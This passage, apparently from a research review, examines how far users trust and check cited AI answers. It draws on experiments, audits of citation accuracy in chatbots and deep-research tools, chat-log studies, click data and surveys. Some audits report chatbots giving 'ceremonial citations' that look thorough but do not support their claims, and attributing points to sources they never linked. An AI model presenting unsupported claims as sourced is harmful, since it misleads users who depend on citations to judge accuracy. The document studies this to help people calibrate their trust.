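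For many searches, deciding before seeing the tool's answer would also help little. Kim and colleagues left this step out of their medical experiment because they didn't expect people to know the answers. The tenant could guess how much the landlord owes her, but comparing her guess with the tool's answer wouldn't show her which was right. It would be more useful to have her read the cited passage before she sees the tool's conclusion.

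In open-ended writing, people can accept part of an AI answer without deciding to. Welzel and Vincent asked 47 people to write an analysis and a creative text about a short story, and gave them an AI suggestion for some of the tasks. For the analysis, the suggestion was a finished answer. Texts by participants who saw it shared an average of 12.8% of their distinct words with it, compared with 10.4% for those who hadn't seen it. For the creative text, the suggestion was an outline, and the overlap was similar whether participants had seen it (8.7%) or not (8.2%). An outline may leave writers more room for their own wording, but the experiment used each kind of suggestion for only one task, so the tasks may explain the difference.

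The researchers then built a writing tool with bars that show how closely a draft resembles the AI text the writer has consulted, meant to make writers notice what they have borrowed. Of the four students who tried it, one described working to bring the bars down, while another saw the bars and decided they could rely on the AI more. The tool seems to have made people more aware of their borrowing, but it doesn't help them find errors, because the bars rise as much for a false sentence as for a true one copied equally closely. The suggestions in the larger study contained no planted errors either, so neither part measured overreliance.

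A 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, suggests why awareness may not be enough. The researchers inserted plausible misinformation into an AI model's responses while 77 people used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task carefully. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway.

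### Seeing a tool make mistakes

Users might also learn to doubt a system by watching it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of its performance and bid to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A higher bid gave them a better chance of using the tool, and they never paid more than they had bid.

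Someone who expects the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate can estimate the value of a chance by multiplying that rate by 50 cents, ignoring the effort of writing the request.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of one chance | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People correctly bid less after seeing more errors, but the average bid fell by only six cents from the best tool to the worst, while the value of a chance fell by 20. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. Participants had to write the requests themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain why they bid so little for the best tool. Those doubts explain less well why bids differed so little between a tool that failed once and one that failed half the time, even though participants had just read the percentages.

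Anthis and colleagues also expected mistakes on simple diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. If the same holds for text, a search tool that gets a simple date wrong may not make its users any warier than one that misreads a complicated statute. Participants saw a sketch of each new diagram before they bid, but not the tool's attempt at it, so they bid low when they doubted the tool would succeed. The experiment therefore could not test whether people who had watched more failures would be better at recognising the next one.

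## Audits of whether citations support the text

Whether users trust cited answers too much or too little depends on how often the answers and their citations are right. Most of the experiments can't measure this for real systems, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. Theta was designed to be wrong half the time, while a real search engine might be wrong one time in five or one time in fifty. Auditors measure the accuracy of working AI systems by asking them questions and checking the answers, the citations or both.

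### Recall, precision and truth

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims in the answer

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations in the answer

When recall is low, readers can't confirm many of the claims from the links. When precision is low, many of the links they open will waste their time or mislead them. In the deposit answer, the citations fully support only the deadline claim, so recall is 1/3. One of the two links supports its claim, so precision is 1/2. The share of true claims is 2/3, because the address claim is also true, though it has no link.

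A company could improve both scores without making the answer more accurate. If the tool dropped its link to the tenants' guide, precision would rise to 1, but the false penalty claim would remain. If it kept that link and added one that supported the address claim, recall and precision would both rise to 2/3, but the tenant might still demand $2,000.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, carried out the first large audit of such products, using human judges to assess four of them. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their statements, with a range from 63.6% to 89.5% across the four. Recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI.

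Later audits use similar measures under other names. *DeepTRACE* (2025) calls precision "citation accuracy" and adds "citation thoroughness", the share of all possible accurate citations that an answer includes. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, and ten accurate citations were possible from its sources, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness 4/10. Unlike recall, thoroughness falls when an answer omits redundant citations. If five sources confirm a claim and the answer cites one of them, the reader has the support they need, but thoroughness is only 1/5.

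None of these measures shows whether the cited page is a good source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot may cite a page that itself cites the original source. Such a page can fully support the chatbot's sentence while repeating someone else's mistake.

### News answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined chatbots' answers to questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots, and their journalists judged 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%).

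| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

The sourcing category includes answers without links, links that don't support their claims and links to pages that don't exist. Because it combines poor recall with poor precision, readers can't calculate either from it.

The chatbots differed greatly in sourcing but hardly at all in accuracy. Each had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22% of its answers. A user who judged them by their citations would have trusted Perplexity far more than Gemini, although the two made serious factual errors about equally often. Within a single chatbot, badly cited claims might still be wrong more often than well-cited ones, which would matter to someone deciding whether to open a link. The published totals don't show whether they are.

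Gemini's 72% may also overstate how often ordinary users encounter the problem, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. 54% of Gemini's answers included a claim about their sources that was incorrect or impossible to verify. One answer credited several points to CBC News but listed five links, none to CBC. The EBU suggests the opening request may have caused this. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, so readers had no cited page to check.

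Some wrong answers had accurate citations. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes how Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot accurately cited a 2023 news story, but Sweden had joined in 2024. A reader who opened the link would have found that the page supported the answer, and could have caught the mistake only by noticing the story's date or checking another source.

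Other citations did not help readers judge whether the answer was right. ChatGPT gave detailed figures on China's exports, but many of them appeared in neither of its two sources, and a journalist at the Swiss broadcaster SRF found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were right. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of thorough research without supporting the claims.

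The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, so its own results allow a rough comparison over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance, since there were only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The first round used paid versions of three of the four chatbots and the second used free ones, so if paid versions are better, the comparison understates the improvement.

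### Long research reports

Some AI tools run dozens of searches and write a report with many citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task, using questions from a set of 130. For each cited sentence, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts. An AI model judged relevance and factual support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its factual support verdicts by hand. The table shows results for six of the 14 models.

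| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, is close to citation precision, because a sentence fails if the cited page doesn't mention the fact, even when the fact is true. Going by the table, a reader who clicked a link in one of these reports would nearly always reach a real page, usually on the right subject, but would often not find the claim there.

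Some citations still fail in obvious ways. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited a broken link for a claim about counting bus passengers from video.

Newer models did not always cite better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5. The leading chatbots now use newer models than any of these, and the trend is too uneven to be a good basis for predicting how well those models would cite.

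Citations got worse when models were allowed to search more. As the researchers raised the maximum number of times a model could use its tools from 2 to 150, the share of cited sentences that passed the third check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many passages. A chatbot that answers a quick question after one or two searches may therefore do better than the models in the table.

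Other tests of long reports give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that one benchmark found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from the same benchmark, yet none of the models they tested exceeded 77%. In DRACO, a 2026 test based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

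Part of the disagreement may come from how auditors match links to sentences. Onweller and colleagues' program assigns a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If the link was meant only for the last sentence, the others can count as failures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instead has people decide from the surrounding text which citations belong to a sentence. Onweller and colleagues also ran the models in their own research tool, so their figures don't directly describe the commercial versions of ChatGPT or Gemini.

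### The voting test of October 2026

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The firm Dewey Digital took the test questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what voters type. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

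Error rates varied widely between the services. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven services contributed equally to the sample, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% for the other four. A voter whose trust matched these rates would therefore trust some services much more than others.

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would start using official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works (The News International, *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms*, 2026). The announcement of the test results dates the sample only to October, so the rate of one in three may describe Claude before this change, after it, or both.

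The test measured errors in the answers but not in the citations. By late October, Dewey Digital had collected almost 1.6 million citations, about ten per answer. The announcement classifies them by type of website (17% came from local and regional news outlets, 10.8% from national outlets and 4.6% from campaign websites) but doesn't report how often the cited pages supported the answers. A correct deadline might have come with a link to an irrelevant page, and a wrong one with a link to an official page that gave the right date. Voters who open links would be much better protected in the second case, but an error rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

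### How the choice of questions changes the rate

An error rate depends on the questions asked as well as on the chatbot. The journalists in the EBU audit found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same chatbots would have an error rate of 28.5% in an audit split evenly between two such questions, and 12.9% if only one question in ten were of the harder kind. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect on citations. NeevaAI's citation recall was 55.3% for essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, and 72.5% for keyword searches based on wikiHow articles.

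Voting rules are difficult for a search tool. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places depend on the state, county or precinct and change with every election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that only 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai concern elections or voting. Claude's error rate on voting questions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other questions, although it is the relevant rate for someone who wants to know when to register.

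Some tests use tasks that few people would give a chatbot. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes a test in which eight AI search tools failed more than 60% of the time when asked to identify 200 news articles and credit their sources. This result is useful to publishers who want credit for their work, but it is a poor estimate of how often readers get wrong answers.

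An audit's failure rate can depend even more on how it defines failure than on which questions it asks. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test by Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but most of these were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter.

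The narrower rates are more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They also matter for choosing a format, because in the calculation based on Theta, sources alone beat sources with an explanation only when accuracy is below about 57%. An AI service that gets four out of five answers right, roughly the level in the news audit, is well above that threshold. Claude got two out of three voting questions right, which is much closer to it.

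### What rarer errors mean for checking

As citations improve, readers have to check more of them to find a failure. If a share *q* of citations fail, a reader who opens links at random has to check an average of 1/*q* citations to find one that fails. The table assumes that each check takes a minute, as in the deposit example.

| Citations that fail | Average checks to find one | Time |
|---|---|---|
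| 50% (the deposit answer) | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 25.5% (average in Liu and colleagues' audit) | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 5% | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

A check is worth making if the harm an error would cause, multiplied by the chance of finding one, outweighs the effort of checking. At a failure rate of 1%, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cause the reader more than 100 minutes of trouble. A false claim about a $1,000 deposit could easily do that, but a wrong closing time for a café probably would not. It is therefore sensible for readers to stop checking trivial answers as a tool improves, but they may also stop checking important ones because the two look alike.

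Better accuracy can raise the overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that users accept, while reducing the number of errors they accept. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users check half of the answers and catch every error in that half. They accept 50 wrong answers. If the tool improves until only 20 answers are wrong, and users respond by checking just 5%, they accept 19. Overreliance has risen from 50% to 95%, but the number of accepted errors has fallen by more than half. If the tool had improved only to 60 wrong answers, the same drop in checking would have left users with 57 accepted errors, more than the original 50. Which case applies would depend on how much people cut back on checking as errors become rarer.

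Highlighting doubtful claims can save more time as errors become rarer. If one citation in 100 is bad and each takes a minute to check, flagging the five claims that match their cited pages least closely may let a reader find the error in five minutes instead of up to 100. But if the bad citation is not among the five, the reader finds nothing wrong and has even less reason to check the other 95.

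## What users do and say outside experiments

Participants in most of the experiments knew that researchers were studying their judgement, and they rarely chose the questions. Chat logs and browsing records show how people treat answers to their own questions. These records almost never show whether an answer was right, so researchers can use them to measure checking but not overreliance.

### Asking for evidence in real conversations

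Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs, each consisting of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from two collections in English. ShareChat contains conversations with several chatbots that people had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to their release. A language model sorted each user message into one of four categories:

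- Checking: the user asks for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation.
- Challenging: the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a different one.
- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.
- Not qualifying: the answer contains nothing to check, or the message doesn't engage with it.

The first three categories make up 368,644 qualifying pairs. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

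If the tenant asked "Where does it say that?" about the penalty, her message would count as checking. If she replied that the penalty applies only to unregistered deposits, it would count as challenging. If she asked how to send her new address, it would count as accepting, even if she had spent ten minutes reading the tenants' guide, because the logs don't record clicks or searches elsewhere. If she read the answer, closed the window and demanded $2,000, she wouldn't appear in the data, because Biswas and Lin had to leave out answers without a reply. Those answers are often the last in a conversation and may be the ones people act on.

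The language model also mislabelled some messages. One person reviewed 200 messages from each of the three qualifying categories without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 92% of the challenges, 89% of the checks and 81% of the acceptances. If all the wrongly labelled acceptances were checks or challenges, the true rate would be about 40%. Nobody else reviewed the same messages, so it is unclear whether two people would agree on which are checks and which are challenges.

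### Answers that mention evidence without a link

In 31.9% of the qualifying pairs, the answer referred to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% of the answers contained an explicit web address. The first figure comes from a program that matches phrases, and a small review found that about a third of its matches were wrong. Correcting for these errors lowers the share to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

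But many users probably saw sources that the records don't contain. The ChatGPT and Gemini exports don't preserve source lists the way Perplexity's and Grok's do. Even in Perplexity's records, only 0.5% of answers contain an explicit web address, although the company says it backs all its responses with citations. Perplexity's exports store sources in separate fields, which let Biswas and Lin look more closely. They found wording that resembled a citation in 10.3% of Perplexity's answers. About 40% of those, or 4.1% of all Perplexity's answers, had no source anywhere in the record, though some of these may also have shown a source on the screen.

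We therefore can't tell from the figures how often chatbots cite authorities without showing a source. But the figures do show why an auditor should count mentions of authorities separately from visible sources, because a company could raise a score based on phrases such as "research suggests" without adding any links.

### What kinds of answers people question

Biswas and Lin also compared how users responded to answers with and without certain features, adjusting for opening topic, position in the conversation, answer length and model. The table shows how many times as high the ratio of checks to acceptances, or of challenges to acceptances, was when the feature was present. If users check 10 answers for every 100 they accept when the feature is absent, a value of 1.10 means they check 11 when it is present.

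| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Explicit web address (less detailed adjustment for the model) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Uncertainty wording was the only feature with a statistically significant difference between the two columns, and the difference was just 6%. This result gives designers little reason to expect that adding hedges will get users to ask for evidence. The result is consistent with the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person hedges led people to search the web more often, because a chat log wouldn't show those searches.

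None of these figures shows that a feature caused the response. A chatbot may hedge because a question is hard, and users may query the answer to a hard question even when the chatbot doesn't hedge. Similarly, a user who already doubts an answer may ask for web addresses, receive them and keep arguing. In conversations that began as a search for information, the values for web addresses were only 1.25 and 1.23, and both could be due to chance.

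The features of an answer hardly predicted what the user would do next. Predictions based on them scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, type of request and position in the conversation scored 0.59.

Much of the questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Technical errors may be easier to notice, because users can see that code has failed without checking a source. Clicks on sources were similarly uneven in the experiment with Theta.

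### Clicks on sources in search results

The best-known figures on clicks come from *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), in which the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025, these adults made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| After visiting a results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
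|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

If people open a source on one visit in 100, and a quarter of citations fail, as in the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, they will open a failing one about once in 400 visits. They could therefore use such a tool for months and learn little about the quality of its links.

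The 1% is an estimate, because the researchers didn't observe clicks directly. They ran the same searches again in April and counted a click if the next address a person had visited matched one of the first three sources in the summary. This method misses clicks on sources that Google had replaced by then or that were further down the list. In a later analysis of the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) add that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 1%, but it seems unlikely to be ten times as high.

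People may also click less on pages with AI summaries because of what they are searching for. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but 8% of those with one or two. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for differences between people, and summaries were still associated with fewer clicks and more ended sessions. People varied in how likely they were to click, and someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result.

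Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provide evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. In January and February 2026, they had American participants install a Chrome extension and recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up for 374 randomly chosen people, while another 396 saw Google's normal pages. When Google produced an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. People clicked on no outside website in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. On searches for which Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as would be expected if the overviews caused the difference.

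The reduction occurred only when the overview was at the top of the page, as it was in more than 80% of cases. Hiding the overviews didn't change how people rated the ease of finding information or the quality of the results, and over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. People without the overviews opened more pages, where they could have found the evidence for themselves, but Agarwal and Sen didn't test what people believed afterwards, so we can't tell from the ratings which group ended up better informed.

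Agarwal and Sen wrote on the competition-policy website ProMarket that about 8% of clicks went to sources inside the overviews. If this is a share of outside clicks on searches with an overview, it amounts to about three clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew's 1% but still very few.

In autumn 2024, *The Washington Post* tested AI answers in its archive search (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*). Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the ordinary results, and the rest saw only the ordinary results. About 14% of searches with AI answers led to a click on a cited article, but clicks on ordinary results were 21 percentage points less common than in the other group, so fewer searches led to an article overall.

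The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that these readers were more careful. People who search a newspaper's archive often want an article to read, and the cited ones were on the same site. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click to get more detail as well as to verify the answer, and that those who don't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest. Readers with AI answers were also 11 points more likely to search again without opening an article. Some of these searches may have been attempts to check the answer, and others may have been new questions.

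### What people say they do

Survey results are more reassuring. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified a chatbot's responses some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

The question listed seven ways to verify an answer. Looking for more information online was the most common, followed by reviewing the chatbot's sources and checking what other people online had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common. The list also included discussing the topic with a friend or relative, so someone who occasionally did that but never opened a link would presumably count among the 94.7%.

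About 59% of respondents said they double-checked to make sure information was accurate for their own use, 52% to make sure it was accurate before sharing it, and 39% because the subject was important. Their attitudes were less consistent. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 3.41 with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.10 with a statement that they assume responses are accurate until proven otherwise. Four-fifths had received at least one answer in the previous 30 days that they knew or believed to be false, which doesn't include false answers they failed to notice.

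For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, using mostly open questions about false but plausible statements by ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Some who said they always verified also described accepting summaries without checking them.

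A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the possible consequences. One said they trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be right. Checking more when the stakes are high is sensible, but low stakes don't make ChatGPT more accurate.

Others relied on intuition and checked answers that seemed strange. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a quick test of plausibility, especially when people can't verify an answer, but acknowledge that it can mislead. Intuition is a poor test for a citation that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, because the answer doesn't seem strange.

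About half of the participants said that learning about false statements hadn't changed their trust, while 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of the large drops happened during the survey, when people saw an example of a false answer. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and emails, so the percentages may not apply to German-speaking users in general.

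There is less evidence on people who use AI at work. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. As cited, the 66% doesn't show how often these employees skipped verification, so many of them could truthfully have told Warren and colleagues that they verified some of the time.

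### What people take "confidence" to mean

Before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot with confidence labels and percentages. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the word meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Applied to a label of "85% confidence" on the deposit answer, their interpretations would lead the tenant to quite different conclusions:

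| What "85% confidence" might mean | What the tenant might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | The answer could be wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | One of the claims may be wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from its sources | The tenants' guide mostly says the same |
| The system has already checked the answer | She doesn't need to check it |

The last interpretation is the most worrying because it would lead people to stop checking answers, when the label is meant to help them decide what to check. One participant said that if the chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had verified the answer and she wouldn't need to. Another treated confidence as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself", which is closer to what designers intend.

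Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because numbers seemed more exact. But people can prefer a number without agreeing on what it measures, so the interviews support Google's and Apple's advice to be cautious with percentages. A designer could avoid some of this confusion by replacing "confidence" with a statement of what the system did, such as "We compared this sentence with the linked page."

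One participant said that a link made it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research". Some thought one credible source was enough, while another wanted at least ten. Participants liked excerpts because they made checking easier, and one said she probably wouldn't check the information behind a link if she was in a rush. With only eight participants, all young people, the study can't show how common these views are. But their answers suggest that people in the team's later experiment may have understood the same confidence display in different ways, which could explain why the displays had such small effects.

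### Why reported and observed checking differ

The surveys suggest that nearly everyone checks sources, although almost nobody appears to in the browsing data. Two surveys on AI and news by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, help to explain the gap. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries and reports that 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. The survey in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through from chatbots to news sources.

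| Evidence | What counts as checking | Counted out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Says they verify some of the time | AI users | 94.7% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Says they always verify | AI users | 38% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Says they always or often click links | People who saw AI answers in search | 33% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Says they always or often click through to news sources | All respondents | 4% |
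| Biswas and Lin | Asks for support or disputes the answer | Qualifying answers with a reply | 28.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Opens a cited article | Searches with an AI answer | About 14% |
| Pew Research Center | Opens a cited source | Visits to pages with an AI summary | 1% |

The 4% is low mainly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, 42% said they always or often clicked through, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

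The wording of the question also affects how many people say they always verify. Warren and colleagues found 1.4%, while Ryser and colleagues found 38%. The difference in samples alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone asked a general question about verification may say they always check, but choose a lower frequency when rating seven specific steps one by one.

Counting the people who ever check answers also gives a much higher figure than counting the answers they check. Suppose 100 people each read 100 answers, and 96 of them check five answers each. Then 96% of people check some of the time, but fewer than 5% of all the answers get checked. The 94.7% who told Warren and colleagues that they sometimes verify answers could therefore all be telling the truth, even if people open sources as rarely as Pew found.

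The 33% who say they always or often click links are harder to reconcile with Pew's 1%. If these people clicked links in only a quarter of the AI answers they saw, and saw as many answers as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks on about 8% of answers. Some may have been counting clicks on the ordinary results below the summary. Pew's figures for the two kinds of click add up to about 9%, which would fit only if "often" meant about one time in four and almost nobody else clicked. Exaggeration or faulty memory probably explains the rest of the gap. The Reuters Institute acknowledges both problems with its own figures in its 2026 report.

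Browsing data also miss some checking. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common way to check answers was to look for more information online, but Pew would have recorded a new Google search only as continuing to search. Pew's 1% therefore measures how often people open the sources they are given, and the share of answers they check in any way must be higher. Experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues found higher rates, about 10% and 25% of cited answers, but Ding and colleagues counted pointing at a citation number as checking, and both teams had asked participants to evaluate answers.

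Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is higher partly because asking a follow-up question takes a few seconds and doesn't require leaving the conversation. But a follow-up question is a weaker check than opening a source, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim, and follow-up messages rarely changed people's answers in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues.

The motives people report are more encouraging than the click rates. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, wanting more detail was the most common reason for clicking through from a chatbot, but chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. If people click mainly when an answer is important or doubtful, a low average click rate could still include many of the checks that matter most. Pew's figures can't show whether this happens, because they combine searches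 for a café's opening hours with searches about medicines. Whether people check what is important or what seems doubtful also matters. A tenant who checks claims that involve a lot of money would open the tenants' guide and find the condition, but one who checks only what seems strange would probably accept the penalty claim, which sounds reasonable and has a link.
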